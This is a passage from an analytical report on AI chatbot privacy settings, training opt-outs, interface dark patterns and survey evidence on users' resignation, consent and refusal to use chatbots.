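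Turning off history does not turn off personalized ads or personalized results, which have their own settings. Google explains the setting for personalized results in *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*. Even with that setting off, Google still adjusts what users see to their location and recent searches. It also continues to collect data that it does not associate with their accounts.

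### Gmail, Photos and Calendar in AI search

Google's Personal Intelligence feature can use data from people's other Google apps to tailor its AI answers. If someone asks AI Mode for restaurants on an upcoming trip, it can look up the hotel booking in their Gmail. When Google announced a wider American release in March, it stressed that users choose whether to connect their apps (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). By June the feature had reached nearly 200 countries and could use Calendar as well as Gmail and Photos, according to Silva's *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (2026).

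Google also said in its announcement that its models "don't train directly" on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. But according to a Google help page from April 2026, AI Mode makes summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails and photos, and Google trains on those. If an email is short or especially relevant, the summary may be the email itself. For example, if a clinic writes "Your nerve test is on Tuesday at 10" and the patient asks AI Mode to help plan her Tuesday, Google could train on the whole message, although it says it takes steps to reduce personal information first. Human reviewers also see a subset of this material. If she later disconnects Gmail, anything already in her search history stays there until she deletes it.

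Refusing is easy because nothing happens until the user connects an app. Google's card offering the feature in Gemini has a "Don't connect" option beside the choices to connect some or all apps. Silva still doubts that people will have much real choice, because features that launch as experiments tend to become defaults.

### Interfaces that discourage refusal

Preselecting consent is the simplest way to discourage refusal, since most people never change a default. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it showed existing users a pop-up with the new terms and a training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed Accept without touching the switch agreed to training. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* gave instructions for readers who had "pressed that Accept button too fast". Anthropic (2025) told users that after October 8 they would have to make a selection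 to continue using Claude. Christakis nevertheless counts this among the more visible opt-outs he studied, because the pop-up put the choice in front of everyone.

Google preselected consent less visibly when it changed its Search settings. It carried over people's earlier choices, so history stayed off for anyone who had turned it off. For people who had left history on, Google also turned on a new "Save Media" setting, which stores the images, files, audio and video they use in searches. It notified users by email. Google's stated reason was that people could then return to earlier image searches or voice conversations. But it also uses the saved media to develop AI models, so people who had agreed to a record of their typed searches were now also giving Google photographs and recordings, unless they noticed the email and turned the setting off.

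Companies can also put a setting, or its exceptions, where few people will look. On the social network X, the setting that stops Grok from training on a user's posts and chats is under a heading about "Third-party Collaborators". Rating a reply can override the opt-out, but Christakis found that the warning about this appears only on a help page.

The wording can also add pressure. King and colleagues consider OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", a way of making people feel guilty for refusing. The effect is probably small for people who have already found the switch, but they can't tell from the label that it concerns their own conversations.

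Repeated prompts exploit privacy fatigue because companies usually stop asking once a user agrees but may ask again after she refuses. In a hypothetical case where a tired user has a 10% chance of agreeing to each prompt, she has about a 65% chance of agreeing at least once in ten prompts.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined cookie pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum standards it drew from European law. In a field experiment with 40 people, removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and the pop-ups concerned cookies, so the figure may not carry over to chatbots. The experiment also does not show how people felt about agreeing, since someone who clicks Accept because she sees no other button may be in a hurry rather than resigned.

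### When private chats became public

In August 2025, researchers discovered that people could find ChatGPT conversations through Google. Tran, Lu and colleagues write in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* that users had shared these conversations inadvertently and that the conversations exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. They came from a feature for sharing chats, which OpenAI had opened to search engines. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon was also posting shared Nova chats for search engines to index, though without the user's name.

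Another exposure occurred in December 2024, when WotNot, which builds chatbots for other businesses, left more than 340,000 private chat logs in an unprotected cloud system. Few of the people affected had probably heard of the company.

Users also learned that strangers could be reading their chats. In 2025, contract workers who reviewed conversations for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw information that identified users, and reporters identified at least one person from chats they were shown.

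Opting out of training would not have prevented the first two exposures. ChatGPT users could have avoided theirs by not using the sharing feature, but the only sure protection for people using WotNot's chatbots was to type nothing sensitive. Someone who reads about all these cases could reasonably conclude that settings don't protect her from a company's mistakes, but she would be wrong to conclude that they do nothing.

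Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that users became more aware of privacy after security incidents. This finding doesn't show whether they also became more resigned.

### Do companies cultivate resignation?

The companies say they collect chats to improve their products. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it. Google says its reviewers look for inaccurate or harmful replies and suggest better ones. It also says it keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case of a system failure. King and colleagues report that Microsoft argues varied conversations help its Copilot chatbot serve regional languages. Anthropic told users that their data would help it detect harmful content and improve Claude's coding and reasoning.

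These are plausible reasons for wanting the data, but they do not explain why the companies assume consumers' consent instead of asking for it. The same companies generally do not train on business customers' data by default, so they can run a chatbot without training on its users' chats. The most likely explanation is that far fewer consumers would take part if they had to opt in.

Draper and Turow's claim that companies cultivate resignation has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading is that ordinary business practices leave people feeling they have no control, whether or not anyone planned it. The audits make this believable because they describe scattered rules, opt-outs with exceptions, and a Gemini setting that makes people give up their history to refuse training. Users also have to trust that the settings work, because they cannot check.

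Neither audit provides evidence for the stronger reading, that companies want people to feel helpless, and Christakis writes that his findings "do not reveal a landscape of abuse". Some evidence points the other way, since OpenAI made refusing easier and Google asks before it connects Gmail. A company that wants data also doesn't particularly need resigned users, because contented users would supply just as much.

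Neither audit measured how users felt, so even the weaker reading needs other evidence. A researcher could compare ChatGPT users, who can opt out of training without losing their history, with Gemini users, who can't. If Gemini users were more resigned, that would give the claim some support, though the two groups may have differed to begin with. Surveying the same people before and after a company changes its settings would be better. OpenAI's move from a request form to a switch and Anthropic's change of default in 2025 would both have suited such a study.

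## National surveys of people's sense of control over their data

Privacy settings give people some control over their data, but what people do depends on how much control they think they have. Most Americans tell pollsters they have very little control. Some researchers argue that this feeling explains why people hand over their data, but that is much harder to show with a survey than the feeling itself.

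### How many Americans are resigned

Joseph Turow's group at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication has twice surveyed Americans to estimate how many are resigned to having little control over what marketers learn about them. In February and March 2015, interviewers telephoned 1,506 adults who used the internet or email at least occasionally and read them a list of statements in random order. The group counted people as resigned if they agreed both with "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online" and with a statement on the same subject that began "I've come to accept that I have little control." It found that 84% wanted control, 65% had come to accept that they had little, and 58% agreed with both.

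*Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, conducted in August and September 2022. It covered 2,014 adults, 1,919 online and 95 by phone. Of these, 91% wanted control over their data, 79% felt they had little, and 74% agreed with both. Facebook funded the survey through an unrestricted grant.

The rise from 58% in 2015 to 74% in 2022 is hard to interpret because the statement changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe". Someone who knows she has little control and is still furious about it might reject the 2015 wording but agree with the 2022 wording. Most people also answered on a screen in 2022 instead of talking to an interviewer, which can change how they respond. Agreement with the statement about wanting control rose by seven points even though its wording stayed the same, so the new wording probably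 doesn't explain the whole increase. Opinion may also have shifted because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which happened between the two surveys. Giving half the 2022 sample the old wording would have helped to separate these explanations.

Polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, show a decline in the share of adults who feel they have little or no control over the data companies collect. The share was 81% in 2019 (Abril, 2019, *Americans to Companies*). By May 2023 it was 73%, based on a survey of 5,101 adults (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023, *How Americans View Data Privacy*). The sense of lacking control is clearly widespread, but there's no good evidence that it has been growing steadily.

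Pew did not ask the same people whether they wanted control, so some of that 73% may not care. The Annenberg figures suggest this group is small. In 2022, 79% of adults felt they had little control and 74% were resigned, so only about 5% felt they lacked control without saying they wanted it.

People can agree that they have "little control" over their data without believing that trying to protect it is pointless. In the 2022 survey, 74% of adults counted as resigned, but only 46% agreed that trying to protect their personal data made no difference. At least 28% therefore counted as resigned without agreeing that effort made no difference. Draper and Turow's theory applies best to people who think trying is useless. Someone who thinks she has a little control might well opt out of having a chatbot train on her data if she knew she could.

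All of these surveys also miss people who don't respond. The response rate was 10% in 2015, 4.5% for the 2022 Annenberg survey (counting everyone who declined to join the panel), and 3% for Pew's 2023 survey. Pollsters weight their results to match the population on traits such as age and education, but they can't do the same for attitudes to privacy, which no census measures. People who hate giving out personal information seem unlikely to join a panel that keeps asking for it, so the surveys may miss the most guarded people.

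### Confidence without control

Pew's 2023 survey also asked adults about managing their privacy online. It found that 78% trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their personal information, while 61% were skeptical that anything they did would make much difference, so at least 39% held both views. They resemble the German participant who knew how to protect data but thought it wasn't worth the effort.

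In Pew's survey, 37% felt overwhelmed by figuring out what to do, which is the closest Pew came to measuring privacy fatigue. Far more people doubted that protection works, and 29% said privacy was not that big a deal to them.

Pew Research Center has asked less about search engines, but its *Americans concerned, feel lack of control over personal data* (2019) found that about half of Americans felt they had no control over who could access their search terms. The same year, roughly six in ten thought it impossible to go through daily life without companies or the government collecting data about them, a fairly direct measure of privacy fatalism. This fatalism did not make people content, as 81% thought the risks of companies' data collection outweighed the benefits (Pew Research Center, 2019).

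Pew's newer questions are about AI and don't quite measure control over data. In 2025, a majority of respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives (Pew Research Center, 2025), and a majority felt they had little or no control over whether it is used (Pew Research Center, *AI in Americans' lives*). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expected it to become more secure.

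Six in ten people in the 2026 survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. At least three in ten must therefore read them while expecting AI to make their information less secure. This is weak evidence of a privacy paradox, because search engines show the summaries whether or not users ask for them, so reading one is hardly a decision to accept anything.

Small changes in a question can also change a poll's results. In an undated poll reported in Ipsos' *Everyone is concerned about data privacy*, 73% of Americans felt they lacked control over how companies use their data, the same share Pew found. But 53% in the Ipsos poll felt they understood how companies collect and use their data, whereas 67% told Pew in 2023 that they understood little or nothing about what companies do with it.

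### Outside the United States

European figures look milder, partly because the question was different. The European Commission's 2015 Eurobarometer survey interviewed about 28,000 people in the 28 countries then in the European Union. Among those who gave personal information online, 15% felt they had complete control over it, 50% felt they had partial control, and 31% felt they had none. People who felt they had a tiny amount of control would probably have chosen "partial", but in Pew's survey they would have chosen "very little" and been counted in the 73%. The Eurobarometer therefore shows that feeling a lack of control is common in Europe too, but it can't show whether Europeans are less resigned than Americans.

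In 2014 the advertising network McCann published a survey of more than 10,000 people in eleven countries, including the United States. McCann reported that 71% worried about how much online stores knew about them and that 65% would share their data as long as they understood the benefits, so at least 36% must have said both. The survey is poor evidence about resignation because McCann did not ask whether people felt able to refuse. As Turow and colleagues point out, McCann also did not break down the results by country or explain its method.

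### The supermarket discount

Both Annenberg surveys asked people whether they would accept a hypothetical offer of discounts from the supermarket they visited most in exchange for information about all their grocery purchases. In 2015, 43% said they would. Of those, 57% were resigned and 32% believed in trade-offs, meaning they tended to agree with three statements describing such exchanges as fair or acceptable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center said in a press release, *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds*, that most Americans disclose data for discounts "because they believe that marketers will harvest the data anyway".

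The 2015 figures don't support the claim that people accept data collection because they are resigned to it. Resigned people made up 57% of those who took the discount and 58% of everyone surveyed. Overall, 43% of people accepted, which works out to about 42% of the resigned and 44% of everyone else. The correlation between being resigned and accepting various kinds of supermarket discount was −0.01, effectively zero.

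Belief in trade-offs predicted acceptance of the discount, with a correlation of 0.56. Only 21% of respondents believed in trade-offs, but they made up 32% of those who accepted it. This implies that about 66% of believers accepted, compared with 37% of everyone else.

Turow and colleagues reported no correlation between resignation and accepting the discount, but still defended resignation as the explanation. They argued that resigned people greatly outnumber believers in trade-offs, so a person who gives up data is more likely to be resigned than to be weighing a trade-off. The comparison is correct, but it doesn't show that resignation leads people to give up data, since people who turned down the discount were about as likely to be resigned as those who accepted it.

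The survey probably also undercounts people who think trading data for discounts is fair. One of its three statements was that a discount is a fair exchange for companies collecting information "without my knowing it", and 91% disagreed. A shopper could reject that statement and still think an ordinary loyalty card was a fair deal.

The 2015 interviewers then told people what the supermarket might infer from their purchases. Acceptance fell from 43% to 33% if the store would infer whether they tended to buy low-fat foods, to 27% if it would infer whether they had children and the children's ages, to 21% if it would infer the health of someone in the family, and to 19% if it would infer their racial or ethnic background.

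These drops are hard to explain with the resignation theory. A woman who thinks the store will learn about her family's health whatever she does has no reason to turn down the discount when she hears that it will. About half of those who had accepted changed their answer when the interviewer mentioned health, so they seem to have thought that refusing would protect something. The effect might be weaker in a real shop, because reading people a list of intrusive inferences encourages them to say no, and they lose no money by refusing an imaginary discount.

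The 2022 survey gives the resignation explanation more support. Of its respondents, 47% accepted the discount, and 81% of those who accepted were resigned, compared with 74% of all respondents. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned, among everyone | 58% | 74% |
| Accepted the discount, among everyone | 43% | 47% |
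| Resigned, among those who accepted | 57% | 81% |
| Accepted, among the resigned | 42% | 51% |
| Accepted, among everyone else | 44% | 34% |

In 2022, resigned people were 17 percentage points more likely to accept, a gap too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. The correlation is about 0.15, so resignation is associated with only about 2% of the variation in who accepted.

If resigned people had accepted at the same 34% rate as everyone else, overall acceptance would have been 34% instead of 47%. So even if resignation caused the whole gap between the two groups, it would explain only 13 of those 47 points, or just over a quarter of the acceptances. Turow and colleagues nevertheless write that the people who gave up their data "are simply resigned".

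The gap may have other causes. People on tight budgets may need the discount more and also feel less in control of most things. Or shoppers may have concluded, after years of using a loyalty card, that they have little control, in which case they accepted data collection before they felt that way.

Belief in trade-offs may still have predicted acceptance of the discount better than resignation did in 2022. Half of those who accepted believed in trade-offs, but the paper does not say how common the belief was among all respondents. The most popular statement about fair exchange drew agreement from 39%. If believers made up no more than 39% of the population, at least 60% of them accepted the discount, compared with at most 39% of everyone else. That gap of at least 21 points would be wider than the gap for resignation.

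### Doubt among the well informed

In the 2015 survey, interviewers read out 13 true-or-false statements about marketing practices and the law, and half the respondents got six or fewer right. The more a person got right, the more likely they were to be resigned. This suggests that resignation does not come from a lack of understanding, and that teaching people about data collection would not reduce it. Resignation was also more common among white people and people with more education, but it did not differ by age or sex.

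Better-informed people were also willing to let the supermarket infer more about them, especially those who were not resigned. They may have known how little their grocery list would add to what marketers already had, or they may just have been comfortable with loyalty cards. It is unclear from the survey which explanation is right.

By 2022, the published figures showed little remaining link between knowledge and resignation. The new quiz had 17 statements, and 77% of respondents got nine or fewer right, which the researchers graded as an F. Of all adults, 57% failed and were resigned, 20% failed and were not, 17% passed and were resigned, and 5% passed and were not. Resignation was almost as common among those who failed (74%) as among those who passed (77%), though splitting people into only two groups could hide a gradual rise in resignation as scores increase.

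The failure rate also sounds worse than it is. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would get nine or fewer right about 69% of the time. Many respondents did worse than chance because they chose "don't know", which the researchers counted as wrong. Some statements had little to do with data, such as one on whether travel sites must list the lowest air fares, but others mattered a great deal. For example, only 18% knew that the main American medical privacy law does not stop apps that provide health information from selling users' data to marketers. People who don't know this might enter their symptoms into such an app believing that the law protects that information.

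Pew found a stronger link between knowledge and doubt, and also linked knowledge to action. McClain and colleagues asked adults five questions on privacy and cybersecurity, then compared the 21% who got at least four right with the 24% who got at most one right.

| | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical that anything they do will make much difference | 46% | 74% |
| Have changed social media privacy settings (social media users) | 51% | 83% |
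| Have turned off cookies or website tracking | 49% | 79% |
| Have used a browser or search engine that doesn't track them | 27% | 57% |
| Use a password manager | 20% | 46% |

The best-informed people had the most doubts about protecting themselves, yet they took the most steps to do so. This broad pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. If doubt alone decided who acts, the best-informed people would have done the least. But doubt could still discourage people while knowledge leads them to act, and comparing whole groups can't separate the two effects. Researchers would need to compare equally knowledgeable people with different levels of doubt, which they can do in studies that measure attitudes and behavior in the same people.

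Among adults who were very concerned about how companies use their data, 61% had stopped using a device, website or app because of such worries, compared with 28% of those with little or no concern. The gap is a reason to doubt that stated concern is just something people say to pollsters, although both figures are self-reported.

McClain and colleagues report that 45% of Americans are concerned about companies' use of their data and also frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. This is the survey's best example of a privacy paradox, but it is weak evidence of one. Since 81% were concerned and 56% frequently skipped the policies, about 45% would do both if the two were unrelated. The most knowledgeable people skipped policies far more often than the least knowledgeable (75% against 36%). They may have decided that reading them isn't worth the time.

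### Resigned people who opt out

A survey by the security company Malwarebytes shows that a resignation figure can be misleading on its own. In March 2025 the company polled readers of its newsletter. According to *72% of people are worried their data is being misused* (2025), 70% of respondents felt "resigned that my personal data is already out there" and unable to get it back, but 75% said they opt out of data collection where possible. At least 45% must have said both, so at least 64% of the resigned respondents said they opt out.

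Malwarebytes repeated the poll in January and February 2026 and received 1,235 responses from 72 countries. *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* (2026) reports that 63% of readers felt resigned and 82% opted out where possible, so at least 45% again did both.

These percentages can't be generalized to the public, because people who subscribe to a security newsletter already care about protecting themselves, and those who answer its polls may care even more. Malwarebytes also sells security software, and its figures are not entirely consistent. Its 2026 article gives the previous year's share of resigned readers as 74%, not the 70% first published, and presents the drop to 63% as a sign that fewer people feel helpless.

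The wording makes the overlap less surprising, because a person can believe her old data is gone for good and still try to keep new data private. The Annenberg statements are about control in general and do not separate past data from future data, so some of the 74% of Americans classed as resigned may also have given up only on controlling the data companies already hold.

Incogni, which sells a service for removing people's data from the internet, polled 1,000 Americans in June 2026 for its report *Stressed-out, exposed, and beleaguered by slop*. The poll found that 52% thought a breach was bound to expose their data. Incogni took this as a sign of resignation, but expecting a breach may just be realistic, and 41% of respondents had deleted a social media or messaging account because of privacy concerns.

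### Whether consent is possible

Turow and colleagues concluded from the 2022 survey that individual consent to data collection is "unworkable". Their standard came from medical research, where a person must understand what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse. They counted people who failed the quiz as lacking understanding and people who were resigned as lacking freedom. By that standard, only 5% of Americans could give meaningful consent.

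The researchers want lawmakers to stop treating consent as permission to collect data, whether people have to opt in or opt out. Companies could still choose ads by context, such as showing car ads on a website about cars, but they could not keep a history of what each person looked at. The researchers think laws that let people see, correct or delete their data would not be enough, because using those rights takes the same knowledge and the same belief that companies will listen.

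Marketers reply that consent works because people keep choosing services that use their data, though people can accept a deal without thinking it fair. Other critics accept that consent works badly but think education or clearer information could fix it. The psychologist Sonia Livingstone's group in Britain wants schools to teach children how companies collect and use data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a one-page privacy label in 2009, and Apple and Google later added similar labels to their app stores. Turow and colleagues doubt that any label simple enough to read could describe what companies do, and they cite a 2021 spot check in which the Washington Post found inaccurate labels in Apple's store.

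The 5% figure is a weak basis for abolishing consent. It depends on the pass mark of a quiz that included questions about air fares, and on the assumption that people who feel they have little control over marketers can't choose freely in any particular case. Solove's distinction between general attitudes and specific decisions applies here too, since a woman could fail the quiz, feel resigned about marketers, and still fully understand what she is refusing when Google asks to connect her Gmail to its AI search.

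The 2015 supermarket answers also offer some hope that consent can be repaired. Many people changed their minds when interviewers spelled out what the store could infer, and they were more willing to reveal their taste for low-fat food than their family's health. They could evidently make distinctions once they knew the consequences. But the interviewers explained one store's inferences one at a time, and people only had to listen. No one will do that for each of the thousands of companies that hold a person's data. Consent therefore looks more defensible for a few clearly explained choices, such as whether a chatbot company may train on someone's conversations, than as the legal basis for the whole data trade.

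A ban on keeping purchase histories would also prevent stores from offering the kind of discount that 47% of respondents, including about a third of those who were not resigned, said they would take. The researchers say little about this drawback. Turow and colleagues would presumably reply that much of this acceptance isn't freely given, but their own figures suggest that resignation accounts for at most about a quarter of it.

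They also worry that a resigned public won't be angry enough to demand new laws. Yet 79% of their respondents called it urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information, and 72% of Pew's respondents wanted more regulation of what companies can do with customers' data. People who have given up on controlling their own data may still want the law to protect it, though telling a pollster that Congress should act takes much less effort than getting Congress to act.

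## Surveys of people who use AI chatbots and people who refuse them

About half of American adults never use an AI chatbot, and most of these non-users cite concern about their personal information as one reason. Avoiding a service protects a person's data more thoroughly than any setting. Research on resignation tends to overlook this choice because it concentrates on people who keep using services they mistrust. A survey that covers only users leaves out everyone whose concern kept them away, so it can make it seem that concern never changes what people do.

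### People who stay away

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of the adults in Pew's February 2026 survey never used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The survey asked these 2,502 non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, one at a time.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
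| Lack of interest | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Worry about what companies will do with their personal data | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Doubt that the answers are accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Not knowing how chatbots work | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Fear of other people's judgment | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Non-users who call privacy a major reason make up about 28% of all American adults. Their behavior matches what they say about privacy.

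Many non-users gave up little by refusing chatbots, because they had little interest in them. At least 62% of non-users cited both privacy and lack of interest, and only 16% said that lack of interest played no part. So fewer than one adult in ten was interested in chatbots and didn't use them, for privacy or any other reasons. But mistrust may explain some of this lack of interest, since few people look for uses for a product they expect to spy on them.

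Privacy looks much less important when the question is asked differently. The security company F-Secure polled 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026, without saying how it recruited them. According to F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), its 280 non-users picked their reasons for not using chatbots from a list. Only 11.8% picked stored conversations, while 42.9% picked not trusting chatbots and 42.5% not needing them. Yet when asked which security features would matter to them, 45% of the same people chose one that would prevent the storing or sharing of their data. People may have counted privacy under "don't trust them", or they may not think of it until asked. Either way, the share of non-users who would start using chatbots if they stopped worrying about privacy is probably well below 79%.

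F-Secure also asked whether a strong security guarantee would change non-users' minds, and 51% said they would still refuse. Among the 73 people who objected out of distrust and not lack of need, 70% would still refuse, compared with 51% of the 72 who saw no need. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' theory of cynicism, which suggests that mistrustful people discount a company's promises. The groups are small, however, and the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 34 points. Some people who answered "don't trust" may also have been thinking of wrong answers, which a security guarantee would not fix. F-Secure sells security products, so it had an interest in finding that guarantees win people over, and this result runs against that interest.

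Some people don't use chatbots because they feel they lack the skills, rather than because they object to them. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, including 373 non-users, and about 40% cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle. The respondents volunteered, many of them through social media and newspapers, so the survey probably missed the people least comfortable online. In the United States, 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that younger adults were more likely to expect AI to harm society (48% of those under 30, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over).

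People who refuse to use chatbots for privacy reasons must think that refusing gives them some protection. They may be resigned to data collection by their phones, their banks and Google, but not by chatbots. One British chatbot user took the opposite view, saying that even people who avoid the app are "still hoovered up as a data point".

People who avoid chatbots may still deal with AI companies. Since 60% of American adults read the AI summaries in search results and only 49% use chatbots, at least a fifth of non-users must read the summaries. Chatbot use rose to 49% from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different, so some people who once stayed away have evidently started. Surveying the 2026 non-users again in a year or two would show whether those who start using chatbots have stopped worrying or have decided that holding out is pointless.

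### What a survey of users leaves out

A survey of only chatbot users can miss that people who worry about privacy are less likely to use chatbots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 adults worry about privacy, and that 300 of the worried and 200 of the unworried refuse to use chatbots. Worried people are then a third less likely to use chatbots than unworried people (40% against 60%), and the correlation between worry and use is −0.2. A researcher who surveys only the 500 users finds that 200 of them, or 40%, worry about privacy and use chatbots anyway, which looks like a privacy paradox.

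Many users are worried. Even if all non-users were among the 71% of adults who expected AI to make their personal information less secure, at least 41% of users must have expected the same. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 42% of users turn to chatbots for medical advice. But it asked only non-users whether privacy was a reason for not using chatbots, so these figures don't show how much more worried non-users were.

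*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of 224 people who used ChatGPT at work, reports that those with more privacy concern used it slightly less often (r = −0.14) and for slightly fewer purposes (r = −0.16). It calls these relationships moderate, but concern accounts for only 2% to 3% of the variation in use. The sample excluded employees who were worried enough to avoid ChatGPT altogether, so the correlation among all employees could well be stronger.

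People can also use a chatbot but avoid certain topics. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) looked at women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The women thought chatbots were riskier for privacy than other sources, and generally accepted the risk for the benefits. But they were reluctant to ask about abortion, particularly in states that restrict it. Most surveys would record a woman who asks a chatbot about contraception but not abortion as a user who accepted the risk, even though she avoids the topic she thinks is dangerous to ask about.

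### Why so few users opt out of training

The most detailed survey of what users do to protect their privacy is *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues. They recruited 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least monthly, without mentioning privacy in the invitation. Participants reported taking an average of 1.4 of the eight protective steps listed. The most common were deleting chat history (31%) and removing sensitive details from prompts (27%). Only 15 people (7%) had opted out of having their chats used for training.

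Ignorance is the most obvious explanation, because only 61 of the 211 knew they could opt out. About three-quarters (150) of the 196 people who had not opted out did not know they could. Grosse and Ebert (2025) found much the same in mid-2024, as they report in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults and then questioned 906 who used chatbots every week. Most of these did not know that companies could train on their chats or that they could refuse. But half said they removed sensitive data from what they typed, which they could do without knowing about any setting.

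Ignorance and resignation are hard to separate in these surveys. Someone who assumes that privacy settings are useless has no reason to look for them, so she would truthfully answer that she did not know a setting existed.

At least 46 people in the British survey knew about the opt-out but had not used it. Malki and colleagues did not ask them why, but low concern may be part of the reason. Of the ten situations that participants rated, training concerned them least, with 74% not at all or only slightly concerned and 9% quite or very concerned. That 9% is close to the 7% who had opted out, although the survey does not show that they were the same people. Participants were much more concerned about a cyberattack that leaked chat histories (63% quite or very concerned), which opting out of training would not prevent. Since few participants were concerned about training, the one practice the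 setting controls, the low opt-out rate is not much of a paradox.

Survey participants may have been calm about AI training because they didn't understand it. Malki and colleagues suspect that people took it to mean improving an app in some general way, and did not realize that a model can memorize its training data.

The survey also gives a rare measure of whether people think the setting works. Participants saw a made-up privacy screen and chose the most likely result of opting out. 54% chose the correct answer, that the company would stop using future chats but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also forget what it had learned, and only 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway. If people left the setting alone because they thought it was useless, that last group should have been much larger. But the screen didn't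 name a company, and people might have been more suspicious of one from OpenAI or Google.

Most of the mistakes people made were optimistic. For example, 76% expected the company to permanently erase deleted chats at once, although OpenAI can take up to 30 days, and 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from those chats within days. Deleting chats was the most popular precaution, and some of the people who relied on it overestimated how much it protected them.

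Participants expressed resignation mainly in their open-ended answers. Of the 151 people who gave usable answers, 14 expressed cynicism or distrust towards the companies. Some said it made them more careful about what they shared, while others said their data was already everywhere. This is probably an undercount, since the survey did not ask everyone directly whether they felt resigned.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 also found widespread ignorance. The company, which markets itself on privacy and runs its own chatbot, drew respondents from an online panel that people choose to join. It balanced the sample by age, gender and region but did not weight the results. Of those surveyed, 53% did not know or were unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% were uncomfortable with the practice, far more than the British results would suggest.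 DuckDuckGo benefits if people are alarmed, and the wording of its questions may have encouraged alarm. But the survey also included people who don't use chatbots, and they may well dislike training more than users do.

### Users who neither trust chatbots nor avoid them

Unlike the British survey, an American one asked participants to rate how far they trusted the companies. *From Awareness to Practice*, by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, presented in February 2026, reports a survey of 267 chatbot users recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. The sample was young and well educated, with 61% aged between 18 and 34. Asked whether chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly, participants gave an average answer of 1.98 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About 61% felt uncomfortable sharing personal information with chatbots, and 70% were hesitant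 to share medical information.

These answers make trust an unlikely explanation for most of this group. Someone who distrusts a chatbot and uses it anyway may be resigned, may think its answers are worth the risk, or may type in only what they don't mind sharing. The survey had no question about whether people thought they could protect their data, so its results can't show who was resigned.

Gumusel and colleagues asked people how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, and 41% said they were likely to. Another 30% were neutral, which could mean that they were indifferent, had never seen the settings, or doubted the settings would help. The 41% is much higher than the 7% of British users who had opted out of training, but reviewing settings is a smaller step than opting out, and it is easy to say you will do something. Gumusel and colleagues acknowledge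 that questions like this may measure how in control people feel more than what they do.

People who used chatbots every day were more likely than others to say they would review their settings. The theory of privacy fatigue holds that each new prompt and menu wears people down, so heavy users might be expected to care less. However, heavy users may also know better where the settings are, and people who got tired of chatbots may have quit before being surveyed.

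### Refusing to share more for a $200 subscription

Users who already share a lot with a chatbot can still refuse to share more. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. At least 29% must therefore have considered their chats sensitive and still discussed their health in them. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 39%, so an overlap of this size is not very surprising.

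They then asked how willing people would be to give a chatbot access to more of their data in exchange for either more personal answers or a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

| Data the chatbot would get | Average willingness, for more personal answers | Average willingness, for the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 63 | 61 |
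| Search history | 35 | 37 |
| Email | 17 | 25 |
| Device | 21 | 27 |

The average respondent would not hand over search history, email or access to a device, even for a subscription worth $200 a month. Someone who believes that technology companies already have all her data should accept, because she would be giving up nothing new. The refusals suggest that most of these users think they still have something to protect, and that people who are resigned to a company having their past chats do not always accept new requests for data.

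There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Respondents gave up nothing by turning down a hypothetical subscription, just as with the hypothetical supermarket discount in the Annenberg surveys. Tran and colleagues also added these questions after filing their research plan, so they had not committed in advance to how they would interpret the answers.

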